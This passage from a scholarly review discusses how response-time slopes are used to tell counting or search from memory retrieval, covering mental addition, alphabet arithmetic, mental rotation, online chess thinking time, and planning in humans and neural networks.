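In *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies* (1987), Robert Siegler tested the min model by asking kindergarten, first-grade and second-grade children how they had solved each sum. When he averaged all their trials, the model predicted the response times well, as it had for Groen and Parkman. Yet the children reported counting up from the larger number on only 36 per cent of trials. On the others they said they had remembered the answer, counted out both numbers, broken the sum into easier ones, or guessed. The model predicted the times well on the trials where children reported counting up from the larger number, and poorly on the rest.

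The average response times fit a counting pattern because the counting trials contributed so much of their variation. If a child counts up on 36 per cent of trials and answers at a constant speed on the others, each count has to last about 1,140 milliseconds to produce an average slope of 410. Real children's other methods take longer on larger sums, so 1,140 is too high. But Groen and Parkman's 410 milliseconds, which they used to explain the adults' slope, may not be the length of a count in any child.

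In *Selection of Procedures in Mental Addition*, LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz (1996) asked 16 adults the same question. Leaving out ties, the adults reported retrieval on more than 80 per cent of sums with totals up to 10, but on only 47 per cent of larger ones. Most of the problem-size effect therefore came from people using slower methods on larger sums. When they reported retrieval, their times still rose with size, though less steeply and less regularly. Each person attempted each sum only once, so the pattern within the retrieval trials is hard to judge.

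Strategy reports also have drawbacks. Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) found that asking for them can change the methods people use, and that the wording of the instructions can make people more or less likely to report retrieval. People can report only what they notice. If a process is so fast that they notice only its result, they will say that the answer simply came to them, which is how experimenters describe retrieval when they explain the task.

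### Fast counting mistaken for memory

Pierre Barrouillet and Catherine Thevenot (2013) argue that adults' addition contains such a process. They analysed the times of 91 students, who each solved the 16 sums of two numbers from 1 to 4 six times. Almost everyone had assumed that adults know these sums by heart. With ties such as 2 + 2 excluded, the average time rose almost in a straight line, by 20 milliseconds for each extra unit in the total. It also rose by 16 milliseconds per unit of the first number and 23 milliseconds per unit of the second. When students read the digits 2 to 8 aloud, the time rose by only 2 milliseconds per unit, so the effect was unlikely to come from saying the answers.

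Barrouillet and Thevenot reported that the smaller number predicted response times less well than the total did, which is evidence against occasional use of the min strategy. They also considered whether the students had remembered the smaller sums and counted more often on the larger ones. In the 1996 study by LeFevre and her colleagues, however, adults had reported retrieval somewhat more often for the larger sums. A speed of 20 milliseconds per step is too fast for silent counting in words, but Barrouillet and Thevenot suggested that people might move along a well-learned sequence of numbers without pronouncing them. In earlier experiments on short word lists, refreshing one word in memory took about 40 milliseconds.

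Fifteen of the 91 students showed no size effect for either number, and they were the fastest, averaging 629 milliseconds. Another 44, whose times rose with both numbers, averaged 761 milliseconds. Barrouillet and Thevenot inferred that fewer than a fifth of the students relied mainly on memory. They counted a slope of no more than 5 milliseconds per unit as no size effect, and each student answered each sum only six times, so chance must have put some students in the wrong group.

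The earlier study had not asked students how they solved the sums. In *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016) had 90 students solve all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9 six times each. A week later the students solved each sum once more and reported their method after each one, so reporting could not affect the times already recorded. The analysis focused on 51 students who reported retrieving all the very small sums and nearly all the others with totals up to 10, and only on the sums they said they had retrieved. However, each report describes the seventh attempt at a sum, and the student may have counted on some of the first six.

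The 45 sums with totals up to 10 fell into four groups, each with its own slope:

| Group | Examples | Number of sums | Extra time per unit of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small: different numbers, both from 1 to 4 | 2 + 1, 3 + 4 | 12 | 47 ms |
| Medium small: no 1, at least one number above 4 | 2 + 5, 3 + 6 | 18 | −5 ms |
| Plus one: 1 and a number from 5 to 9 | 6 + 1, 1 + 8 | 10 | 7 ms |
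| Ties | 2 + 2, 5 + 5 | 5 | 8 ms |

The slope was steepest for the sums that children learn first and practise most. If slow retrieval came from weak or crowded memories, one would expect the opposite. The result is also hard to explain with the mixture theory, because memory would have to fail occasionally on 2 + 4 but almost never on 3 + 6. Uittenhove and colleagues also discarded responses more than three standard deviations from a person's average, which should have removed some of the slow counting trials that the mixture theory depends on.

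Uittenhove and colleagues suggest that the student briefly represents the first number as a set of items, such as three dots for 3, and matches each one to the next number in the counting sequence. She then continues the count with the second number, so for 3 + 2 she passes through 1, 2, 3 and then 4, 5. Each match takes tens of milliseconds, and she is aware only of the result. People can hold about four items in the focus of attention at once, which would explain why the procedure stops working when either number exceeds four. For those larger problems, they suggest that people do retrieve the answer. They compare the process with Sternberg's memory task, which gives a similar response-time slope.

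People with less working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information over short periods, had steeper slopes on the very small sums. Among the 51 students, the third with the lowest scores took 70 milliseconds longer per unit, and the third with the highest scores took 29. Uittenhove and colleagues found no such relation for the other three groups of sums. If each counting step takes a little longer in a person with less working memory, the delays would add up over several steps and produce a steeper slope. Retrieval may also be slower in such people, but one would then expect their slopes to be steeper across all the small sums.

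The slope for very small sums was 20 milliseconds in the 2013 analysis and 47 in the 2016 one. The experiments used different samples and different lists, one of 16 sums and the other of 81. But if the slope measures how long one step of a well-practised procedure takes, it should not more than double when the surrounding problems change. Interference between stored facts might more easily depend on which other sums a person has recently done, though neither experiment tested this.

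### Which slopes are in dispute

Chen and Campbell (2017), in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, reanalysed the 2016 results and rejected the conclusion. They thought it odd that adults would automate counting from one, because children normally abandon it for the more efficient method of counting up from the larger number. The times also did not follow the total closely enough. Counting through 1 + 4 takes the same five steps as counting through 2 + 3, yet the 51 frequent retrievers averaged 795 milliseconds on 1 + 4 and 4 + 1, and 843 on 2 + 3 and 3 + 2, a difference as large as a whole step. Across all twelve very small sums, those containing a 1 were 51 milliseconds faster than the others after allowing for the total.

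This is a serious problem for counting from one, but it does not appear in the 2013 data. Response times in that experiment averaged 720 milliseconds for 1 + 4 and 4 + 1, and 711 for 2 + 3 and 3 + 2. Chen and Campbell's objection therefore depends on which experiment one trusts.

Researchers disagree most about whether anything changes when one of the numbers exceeds four. The averages below, in milliseconds, are based on the times Uittenhove and colleagues report for all 90 students, and exclude ties.

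| Total | Sums containing a 1 | Other sums |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 756 | none |
| 4 | 779 | none |
| 5 | 817 | 886 |
| 6 | 794 | 919 |
| 7 | 845 | 1,011 |
| 8 | 856 | 1,035 |
| 9 | 806 | 1,011 |
| 10 | 853 | 997 |

In the corresponding figures for the 51 frequent retrievers, Chen and Campbell found that times rose almost linearly up to a total of 8. They rose by 20 milliseconds per unit for sums containing a 1 and by 45 for the others, with no break when a number passed four. Times then dropped for totals of 9 and 10. Chen and Campbell argued that sums making 10 are unusually easy because people know them so well, as earlier studies had found, and that sums making 9 may benefit from being close to them. They also fitted Campbell's interference model to the very small sums and reported that it predicted the times with high precision. In their view, interference in memory makes times rise with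 the total, and the ease of sums near 10 hides this effect at the upper end.

Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, replied that the straight lines appear only when the sums that do not fit them are left out. For sums containing a 1, times rise up to 4 + 1, fall at 5 + 1 and then vary irregularly. They measured a slope of 28 milliseconds per unit up to 4 + 1 and 7 beyond it. For medium small sums the slope was −5 milliseconds, or 1 millisecond without totals of 10. They saw no evidence in the 2016 data that totals of 10 were special, since students answered them no faster than totals of 9. If being close to 10 helped, it should also have helped totals of 11, but those took about 300 milliseconds longer than totals of 10.

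The table supports the reply on this point. Without totals of 9 and 10, the medium small sums have only two totals, 7 and 8, which are too few to establish a trend. But the sums containing a 1 do not show a clean break at four either, because the times rise again from 6 to 8. Thevenot and Barrouillet also object that Campbell's model predicts a similar slope for the other small sums, where they find none. Their rejoinder does not explain the difference between 1 + 4 and 2 + 3.

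Both sides accept that the twelve very small sums have a positive slope, that people usually retrieve ties, and that they use slower methods on many sums above 10. They disagree about whether the slope on the very small sums comes from counting steps or from competition in memory, and whether the 18 medium small sums are truly flat. Chen and Campbell add that the answer could affect teaching, because some proponents of fast counting have suggested revising national standards for school mathematics accordingly. Other researchers study the question by training people on invented addition facts, which lets them control how much practice each fact receives.

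### Finger movements and brain activity

A response time measures only the total duration of a calculation, so some experimenters have tried to observe the steps within it. Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues (2017), in *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*, had 30 adults answer additions and subtractions by sliding a finger up a tablet to a position on a line from 0 to 10. The problem appeared only once the finger was moving, and the tablet recorded the finger's path. The finger headed first towards the larger number, whether that number came first or second on the screen, and then turned towards the answer. Total movement time for additions rose by 21 to 26 milliseconds for each unit of the smaller number.

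When people added different numbers to 5, their finger paths separated about 52 milliseconds later for each unit increase in the added number. Pinheiro-Chagas and colleagues concluded that people start at the larger number and move along a mental number line in steps. This resembles a fast version of the min model, and it conflicts with Uittenhove and colleagues' account, in which people count through both numbers from one. The method may encourage people to move along a mental number line, because it requires them to find a place on a number line. A finger already heading for 5 that turns at a steady rate will take longer to point at 9 than at 6, even if the person retrieved the answer 9 all at once.

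*Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* (Díaz-Barriga Yáñez, Longo and colleagues, 2023) reports brain scans of 128 people in four age groups, from 8-year-olds to adults, taken while they solved small sums in their heads. Children of 8 and 9 still count on many of these problems. The researchers looked for brain regions whose activity in those children rose with the size of the sum, and measured the same regions in the older groups. Those regions should stop responding to size if adults have switched to memory, but if adults still count, just faster, the response should persist only for sums in which both numbers are four or less.

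Response times became less sensitive to problem size with age. In part of the intraparietal sulcus, a fold near the top of the brain, activity became more sensitive to size with age, but only for sums with both numbers up to four. The same was true in the basal ganglia and prefrontal cortex. Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and colleagues, who include Thevenot, say that no other theory they know of predicts a difference at that boundary. They left ties and totals of 10 out of their main analyses, which addresses part of Chen and Campbell's criticism.

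The result fits fast counting better than it fits a simple switch to memory. The evidence is indirect, though, because the intraparietal sulcus is active in many tasks that involve quantity. A stronger response there could instead mean that adults represent small quantities more precisely, without counting through them. The study also compared different people at each age, so it could not observe anyone's counting become automatic.

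## Experiments on practice and transfer to new items

Adults learned to add in childhood, and nobody recorded how often each of them practised 4 + 3 or when, if ever, they stopped counting. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing a task that people must at first compute and training them on only some of its problems. They measure the response-time slope before and after training, and also on the untrained problems. Researchers run an equivalent test on language models by comparing problems that are common in the training text with rare ones.

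A stored answer helps only with its own problem, but a faster procedure should help with any problem it can solve. The last row of the table complicates this distinction.

| What practice changes | Slope on trained problems | Slope on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Answers enter memory | Falls towards zero | As steep as before training |
| Every step of the procedure gets faster | Falls, but stays above zero | Falls just as much |
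| Steps get faster only on familiar material | Falls, but stays above zero | Falls only where the new problem uses that material |

A shallow slope measured once, after training, could come from memory or from a very fast procedure. If the same person is slow on new problems an hour later, and her slope for them is steep, she must be handling the trained ones differently, because general improvements, such as reading the screen or pressing the key faster, would have helped with both.

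### Counting through the alphabet

In alphabet arithmetic, B + 3 = E because E comes three letters after B. Few people know offhand which letter comes five after G, so beginners count through H, I, J, K and L. Gordon Logan, a psychologist then at the University of Illinois, chose the task to mimic the shift from counting to memory that he believed children make when they learn to add.

*Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) describes an experiment in which people judged whether equations such as A + 2 = C were true. Each person worked with ten letters, either A to J or K to T, and the number added ran from 2 to 5. Each person did 480 trials a day for twelve days and so saw every equation 72 times. According to the fuller account in *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic* (Logan and Klapp, 1991), response time rose by 486 milliseconds for each extra letter in the first session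 and by 45 in the twelfth. The subjects could recite the alphabet at about 115 milliseconds a letter, so Logan and Klapp judged 45 milliseconds too fast for anyone to be stepping through the alphabet.

In a thirteenth session, the subjects switched to the half of the alphabet they had not practised, and the slope went back up to about 400 milliseconds. Thousands of trials had apparently done little to improve their counting in general, and most of the gain was specific to the problems they had seen.

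Only eight people took part, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) cite an alphabet-arithmetic experiment by Rabinowitz and Goldberg, in which people who had repeatedly practised the same problems could also apply what they had learned in reverse. Someone who remembers that D, 3 and G go together can start from either letter, whereas practice at counting forwards from D should help much less with counting backwards from G.

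### A race among memories

Logan's explanation, the instance theory, assumes that a person stores a separate memory each time she attends to a problem, and that attending to the problem again retrieves those memories whether or not she wants them. The time it takes to retrieve each memory varies, as does the time it takes to count out the answer, and she responds with whichever answer comes first. On the first trial she can only count. After fifty trials she also has dozens of memories, any of which can supply the answer before she finishes counting.

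The speed-up follows from taking the fastest of many retrieval times. Let the probability that one memory has not arrived after time t be exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the typical time and k the spread. If N memories are independent, the probability that none has arrived is the product of N such terms, exp(−N(t/s)^k). This is the original curve with s divided by N^(1/k), so the average time and its standard deviation both shrink by that factor. With k = 2, quadrupling the number of memories halves the average time, so an average of 1,000 milliseconds for one memory falls to 500 with four, 250 with sixteen and 125 with sixty-four.

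Adding a fixed time, a, for reading the problem and pressing the key gives

response time = a + b × N^(−c), with c = 1/k.

Response times fall with practice as a power function of the number of trials, quickly at first and then more slowly. Psychologists call this the power law of practice and have found it in skills from cigar rolling to proving theorems. Logan argued that the law holds for a broad class of retrieval-time distributions, and that the standard deviation of response times should fall with the same exponent as the average. For true alphabet-arithmetic equations with 2 added, he fitted the curve 384 + 2,052 × N^(−0.317) milliseconds, where N is the presentation number. This gives about 2.4 seconds on the first presentation and 0.9 on the seventy-second. Requiring the averages and standard deviations to share an exponent made the fit hardly any worse.

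The shape of the curve is weak evidence for stored memories, though. Logan acknowledged that most theories of skill predict a power law for the average response time, and that rival theories had made no predictions about the standard deviation that his data could contradict. The average and standard deviation would also fall together if practice sped up every step of a procedure by the same proportion.

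His simulations are more useful for interpreting slopes. He raced procedures of different speeds against a growing set of memories, without letting the procedures or the memories become faster. At the first presentation, the slowest procedure took 97 milliseconds longer than the fastest. By the 32nd presentation, the gap had shrunk to 15 milliseconds. If the two had been scans of one and five digits in Sternberg's memory task, an experimenter would have seen the slope fall from 24 to 4 milliseconds per digit and might have concluded that scanning had become six times faster.

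People may also remember a repeated problem without getting faster at it. In another experiment, Logan showed words and meaningless strings of letters up to 16 times each. Some subjects always judged whether the string was a word. Others alternated between that question and whether they could pronounce it. Repetition sped up the second group less, presumably because what they remembered from earlier trials was often the answer to the other question. But when Logan asked how often each string had appeared, the two groups were equally accurate.

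### Do practised learners still count?

In the alphabet experiments, the problems with 5 added did not follow the smooth curve, because people suddenly became much faster on them after about 24 presentations. Several said they had deliberately memorised these problems because they were the hardest. When Logan tried the task himself, he used psychologists' names as memory aids, such as Gordon Logan for G + 5 = L.

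Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues, in *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks*, argue that this drop made the final slope misleadingly shallow, because by the twelfth session of the 1991 experiment people answered +5 problems faster than +4 problems. From the published graph, they estimated a slope of about 125 milliseconds for the +2, +3 and +4 problems alone. That is close to the speed at which people recite the alphabet silently, so the learners might still have been counting.

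They trained 19 students for 25 sessions to find out whether more practice would remove the remaining slope. In a second experiment, 21 students practised for 12 sessions with numbers from 2 to 6. The slopes below are in milliseconds per letter.

| Experiment | Session | All problems | Without the largest number added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logan and Klapp, 2 to 5 added | 1 | 486 | not reported |
| | 12 | 45 | about 125 |
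| Thevenot and colleagues, 2 to 5 added | 1 | 472 | 536 |
| | 12 | 163 | 286 |
| | 25 | 108 | 217 |
| Thevenot and colleagues, 2 to 6 added | 1 | 441 | 487 |
| | 12 | 163 | 236 |

Response times fell between +4 and +5 when 5 was the largest number added, and between +5 and +6 when 6 was the largest. The drop may be partly because problems at the edge of the set are easy to recognise. Someone trained on A to J sees O as the true answer only to J + 5, and otherwise only as a false answer to J + 4 or I + 5. But the drop remained after J + 5 and its counterpart T + 5 were taken out, so Thevenot and colleagues accepted that some people had memorised the largest problems on purpose.

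Six of the 19 students never showed the drop, and their slope after 25 sessions was still 265 milliseconds per letter. Six others showed it consistently from some point onwards, and three of these later began to answer +4 problems faster than +3 problems too, as if they were memorising the problems with the largest addends first. The other seven showed the drop in some sessions but not in others.

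This result is hard to explain with the simple form of the instance theory. In Logan's simulations, where the procedures took less than half a second, memory won the race on 84 per cent of trials after 32 presentations. Counting letters takes far longer, so memory should win sooner. Yet after seeing each problem 300 times, a third of the students still had slopes that fit counting. Logan acknowledged that some material is hard to remember and that people may fail to store or recall many of their encounters with it, which would slow the shift from counting to memory. The theory gives no way to predict how slow that shift should be.

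The residual slopes do not prove that people were still counting either. In the 25-session experiment, the slope without +5 problems fell from 536 to 217 milliseconds. Everyone may have counted more than twice as fast, or they may have counted at the old speed on two trials in five and remembered the answer on the rest, which would give a slope of 0.4 × 536, or about 214 milliseconds. Thevenot and colleagues suspect that people mixed methods. They also excluded three students from the second experiment whose slopes were flat by the first or second session, because they thought these students had not been counting. But each problem appeared twelve times per session, so some of the three may have been the quickest to memorise the answers.

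Thevenot and colleagues also see a conflict with theories of arithmetic in which people memorise small problems before large ones, since their students memorised the large ones first. This order is less of a problem for theories in which retrieval and counting race to produce the answer. Counting takes longest on the problems that need the most steps, so retrieval should start to finish first on those problems, as Compton and Logan pointed out in 1991.

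A person judging a proposed answer might reject it without working out the right one. In *Do production and verification tasks in arithmetic rely on the same cognitive mechanisms?*, Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2021) had 17 adults produce the answers themselves over 12 sessions. They again found no evidence of a shift from counting to memory, except on the problems with the largest number added.

Logan's side has also argued from false equations. A person who checks A + 4 = C by counting can stop at C and reject the equation before finishing the four steps. Zbrodoff (1999) found that people rejected such equations faster at the beginning of training, and that this advantage disappeared with practice, as would be expected if they no longer counted. But they gained no time on A + 4 = D, where they could also have stopped early. Thevenot's group examined this effect in *Automatization through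 Practice* (2021) and called it into question.

### Transfer within the practised stretch

The steep slope on untrained letters is still the best evidence for memory, but Thevenot and colleagues did not repeat that test. They suggested that future studies examine transfer without the largest problems, since people had probably stopped counting to solve those. Another objection to this evidence is that practice on A to J may teach someone to run quickly through that stretch of the alphabet, so they would be slow on K to T even if they had memorised no answers.

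Some practice effects do come from faster counting along a familiar stretch of the alphabet. After people practised problems such as B + 5 just six times each, they answered the new problem B + 3 about 280 milliseconds faster than comparable problems from an unpractised stretch, and 410 milliseconds faster in a second experiment. Counting from B to G had taken them through E, the answer to B + 3. The gain was smaller for D + 3, which has a new starting letter but an answer on the same path. However, when Logan and Klapp tested trained letters with new numbers added, response times rose with the number added about as steeply as they did for entirely new letters. If their subjects had only become quicker at counting along a familiar stretch, the familiar letters should have helped.

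The two findings are consistent if the amount of training matters. After a few trials, people are still counting and become more fluent with the letters they have just counted through. After many trials, they may rely on remembered answers, which do not help with neighbouring problems. Campbell and Chen applied the same test to adults' simple addition in *No Transfer of Training in Simple Addition* and found that practising sums such as 4 + 3 did not help with 4 + 2 or 4 + 1.

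### Turning shapes

Trained and new items can also be compared in tasks that don't involve counting. In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (1971), Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of objects built from cubes, often turned relative to each other, and asked whether the two objects had the same shape. Response time rose linearly with the angle between the objects, from about one second when they were aligned to between four and six seconds at 180 degrees, as if people were turning one object in their heads at around 60 degrees a second.

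In *Mental Rotation and Orientation-Dependence in Shape Recognition* (1989), Michael Tarr and Steven Pinker trained people to recognise unfamiliar shapes. The subjects learned each shape in one orientation, then practised naming it, or judging whether it was mirror-reversed, in several others. At first, response times rose with the angle from the original orientation, at about the rate found in earlier rotation experiments. With practice, the subjects became nearly equally fast in every practised orientation.

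Tarr and Pinker then showed the same shapes in orientations that nobody had practised. Response time again depended on orientation, but now it rose with distance from the practised orientations. For example, someone who has practised a shape upright and at 90 degrees can recognise it at 110 degrees by mentally rotating it 20 degrees. Tarr and Pinker concluded that people store several views of a shape and rotate a new view to match one of them. Here a single response involves both retrieval and computation, so predicting its time requires knowing which views the person has stored.

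This pattern also helps answer Pylyshyn's objection to the evidence from mental scanning, that people wait for as long as they know a real movement would take. To produce this pattern, a subject acting out a rotation would have to stop doing so for the practised orientations and start again for the new ones, timing each response by the distance from the nearest view she had learned. That is possible, but an instruction to name shapes quickly gives her no reason to do it.

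Tarr and Pinker also found that people took the same time to name mirror images of the trained shapes at every orientation. Memory of those views is an unlikely reason, since the mirror images were new. Tarr and Pinker's explanation is that a flat shape's mirror image, whatever its orientation, can be aligned with the original by a single 180-degree rotation through depth, like turning over a page. Only the axis of rotation changes with the orientation. A person could therefore compute the match by rotation and still take the same time at every orientation, so a flat slope is not enough to show retrieval.

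### Aiming a reach

Samuel McDougle and Jordan Taylor applied similar reasoning to movement in *Dissociable cognitive strategies for sensorimotor learning* (2019). People reached towards targets while a computer displayed a cursor that moved at a fixed angle to the hand. To hit a target with the cursor, they had to aim their hand to one side of it by the same angle. They could work out the aim by mentally rotating it away from the target, or remember where they had successfully reached for that target before.

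With many targets, people took longer to prepare when the rotation was larger, as expected if they were mentally rotating their aim. With few targets, they could rely on remembered reaches, and the size of the rotation affected preparation time much less.

McDougle and Taylor also limited the time people had to prepare a reach, a version of the method Townsend recommended for telling serial from parallel processes. A person who has to move while still rotating her aim should reach somewhere between the target and the correct direction. If she is instead waiting for a memory, she either has it or doesn't, so her reaches should fall into separate clusters. McDougle and Taylor found intermediate directions in the conditions that favoured rotation and clusters in those that favoured memory. Learning spread widely to new targets after rotation but stayed close to the trained targets after remembering.

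The interrupted reaches give evidence about rotation that does not depend on a slope. They also reduce the risk of choosing the wrong new items. If the experimenters had tested only targets right beside the trained ones, a remembered reach might have been accurate enough to be mistaken for a computed one.

The people in these experiments already had a method. They knew the alphabet, could imagine a shape turning, or could tell which way to correct their aim. A slope that returns on new problems therefore shows that a person is running a procedure, but a person who had to search for a procedure would also be slower on new problems. To distinguish running a procedure from searching for one, an experimenter needs a task that lets her vary how many alternatives people have to consider without changing how many steps the answer takes.

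## Thinking time in human and artificial planners

In board games such as chess, every turn ends with one move, but positions differ in how much a player gains by looking ahead. The move that looks best at a glance is sometimes the best one, but it can also lose to a reply several moves later. A player who works out her moves should think longer when looking ahead would change her choice, while a player who recalls them has no reason to. Chess sites record the clock after every move, so researchers can check this across millions of games.

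### What chess players gain by thinking

Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed 519 million moves from 12.5 million games played on the site Lichess in 2019. To estimate what a player could gain by thinking, they used Stockfish, a chess program that gives each position a quick score and then refines that score by searching possible continuations. Search depth is roughly the number of moves the program looks ahead, counting both players' moves.

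They ran Stockfish on each position at depth 1, to stand in for a player who moves on first impressions, and at depth 15, where the program plays above grandmaster level. They converted the scores into probabilities of winning, using the results of real games. The benefit of computation is then

benefit = chance of winning after the best move − chance of winning after the depth-1 move,

with both chances taken from the deep search. In one of their examples, the depth-1 search prefers to take a pawn with the queen. That move allows a rook sacrifice and a forced checkmate, and the deeper search finds a different queen move that prevents it, so the benefit is high. Where both searches pick the same move, the benefit is zero.

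In all eleven time settings, players thought longer when the benefit was greater. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, the average move time rose by about 0.67 seconds in games where each player had 60 seconds in total and by about 6.7 seconds in 600-second games, which is about 1 per cent of the player's starting time in both cases. Move time rose steeply at first and then flattened. It followed the benefit somewhat more closely among players with higher Elo ratings, which measure playing strength from game results. Because Stockfish's initial evaluations might resemble those of strong players, Russek and colleagues replaced them with the predictions of a model trained to copy weaker players, and the pattern remained.

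Many players know their opening moves by heart. To reduce the effect of this on their data, Russek and colleagues left out the first 14 moves of each game, seven by each player. The cutoff is the same whatever a player knows, so someone who has memorised ten moves of an opening still contributes three recalled ones. The data contain signs of this. Russek and colleagues calculated how long players should think from how winning chances fall as the clock runs down, and found that players should be slowest while the clock is nearly full. Real players were faster at the start than in the middle, and Russek and colleagues suggest that they had probably decided on their openings in advance.

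A player cannot know the benefit of thinking before she has thought, so Russek and colleagues also estimated the benefit she should expect. They gave each of the five moves that looked best at depth 1 a range of possible true values, centred on its quick score and wider where that score was less accurate. If two moves seem to win 60 and 58 per cent of the time, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, thinking may well reverse their order, and would raise her chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average. If the weaker move seemed to win only 40 per cent of the time, thinking would add almost nothing.

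Move times followed the expected benefit more closely than the actual benefit. They rose with the expected benefit even in positions where a deep search only confirms the first impression and the actual benefit is therefore zero. The estimate of expected benefit still uses some information that no player has, because the width of each range comes from the depth-15 search.

Russek and colleagues make no claim about how players arrive at these times. In many tasks, response time grows with the logarithm of the number of options (Hick's law). If high-benefit positions also tend to offer more plausible moves, that alone could produce a curve that rises and then flattens, though it would not explain why the curve differs between time settings. Players might also have learned to slow down whenever a position looks dangerous, regardless of what they do during the pause.

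### Whether longer thinking finds better moves

In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues tested whether extra time improved players' moves. They compared two positions that had each come up more than 12,000 times, one where the benefit of thinking was 0 and one where it was about 0.15. Players in slower games thought longer in both, but the increase was much greater in the second, the only one where moves improved with more time. That improvement soon levelled off.

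In the position where slower games brought no benefit, stronger players were faster and still chose better moves. In the other position, weaker players gained most from slower games, while stronger players already found good moves in the fastest ones. Quick, good moves might come from faster search or from memory. Kuperwajs and colleagues tried to avoid memorised openings by choosing positions that arose after the 30th move, counting both players. But thousands of games reached an identical position that late, so many players had probably followed the same well-known sequence, and some may have known the next move as well. People also choose their own time settings, so those who play slow games may differ from those who play fast ones.

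### Estimating how far people look ahead

Another approach is to infer how much people search from the moves they choose, as van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) did in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. Players try to get four in a row on a 4-by-9 board, in a larger version of noughts and crosses. The researchers fitted a model to each person's moves. The model scores positions by the patterns of pieces on the board, builds a tree of continuations from the most promising moves, drops poor branches and sometimes overlooks a pattern. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play in the tree.

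The researchers estimated the model's settings for each person from moves alone, then used its search trees to predict that person's response times. The average correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.35. People tended to take longer where the model searched more, although most of the variation in their times had other causes.

Thirty people then played for five sessions. Their estimated depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session while they played faster, which suggests that they were searching further in less time. From the response times alone, an experimenter might have concluded that they were starting to recall their moves, as Logan concluded about his alphabet learners. In a memory test, stronger players were better at reconstructing the patterns that the model uses to score positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that people who recognise these patterns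 more sharply can evaluate more positions per second. Retrieving patterns would then speed up search instead of replacing it. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) places the study in a long debate about whether expertise comes mostly from pattern recognition or from looking ahead.

These estimates of planning depth depend on the model. The original version gave a depth of four to six moves, more than players reported looking ahead. The estimate fell when the researchers let the model stop searching once its choice was unlikely to change, but the effect of expertise remained.

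In a separate experiment, van Opheusden and colleagues limited 30 people to 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, with the limit chosen at random for each game. Estimated planning depth rose with the limit, but playing strength did not. According to the model, people also overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled the gain from planning deeper. Kuperwajs and colleagues suggest that online chess players may lapse less because they badly want to win.

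Researchers can also build the required planning depth into the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) asked people to connect all the "gems" on a grid with one path that never crossed itself. In some problems, always heading for the nearest gem worked. In others it led to a dead end, and people had to consider up to eight gems at once. The researchers compared each path, up to the person's first backtrack, with the output of eight planning programs that looked from one to eight gems ahead. In every group of problems, people's paths best matched the program with the smallest depth that was enough to solve those problems.

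People's times were less orderly. They took longer to finish on larger maps, where required depth also had a greater effect on finishing time, but what Eluchans and colleagues call view time did not vary significantly with depth. If view time is the time people spent looking before they started drawing, they may have done much of their planning while drawing. They earned more points for finishing sooner, so they had good reason to start early.

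*Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems* reports a similar null result for people looking for wins in board positions. If players had worked out a whole sequence of moves during a long pause, longer pauses should have come before longer runs of quick moves, but pause length and run length did not correlate.

### Routes through a maze

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, had 94 people navigate mazes on a 4 by 4 grid for 20 seconds each. In some mazes, a person first had to find a hidden goal. Each time she reached it, the program moved her to a random square and she had to find her way back. In other mazes the program displayed the best route, so she only had to follow it. Jensen and colleagues used response times in these mazes to estimate how long she took to see the maze and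 press a key, and treated the rest of her response time as thinking. This is close to Donders's subtraction and makes a similar assumption, that displaying the route removes the planning and changes nothing else.

People thought longer the further they were from the goal, and longer before the first step of a route than before later ones. The maze changed every 20 seconds, so they could not have learned the routes beforehand, though they could remember stretches they had just walked. But following a known procedure would also take longer on longer routes, so the effect of distance does not show that people were searching.

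Jensen and colleagues then built a neural network that could either take a step, which used up 400 milliseconds, or simulate a route of up to eight steps, which used up 120. After a simulation, the network received the imagined steps as input, along with its own prediction of whether they had reached the goal. Training rewarded it for reaching the goal as often as possible, and the design did not specify when to simulate. The trained network simulated more often in situations where people thought longer, with a correlation of 0.19 between its probability of simulating and human thinking time. This correlation fell to 0.07 after controlling for distance to the goal. Distance alone had a correlation of 0.27 with thinking time, so it explains most of the resemblance between the network and people.

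Jensen and colleagues ran a test on the network that would be much harder to run on people. Just after the network first found the goal, they made it run a fixed number of simulations and counted the steps it then needed to return. Each additional simulation, up to at least 15, shortened the route. When they blocked the results of the simulations from reaching the network, so that it only ran the extra cycles, the route shortened much less. A simulated route that reached the goal made the network more likely to take the first step of that route, and one that failed made it less likely. The improvement therefore came mainly from what the simulations found, and only slightly from the additional processing.

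They also reanalysed recordings from rats in a similar maze. The time a rat spent at one reward site before leaving for the next did not depend on how far it had to go. Yet during these stops, cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for navigation, fired in sequences that traced paths through the maze. These paths crossed walls less often than chance would predict and passed through the goal more often. The rats had to eat and then wait 5 to 15 seconds before the next reward became available, so they could have planned without losing any time. Stopping times that do not vary with distance therefore do not rule out planning, because it may take place during an unavoidable delay.

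### Extra steps for Sokoban agents

In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner makes the level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play by trial and error on 900,000 levels, without giving it the rules or a search algorithm. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state from one step to the next.

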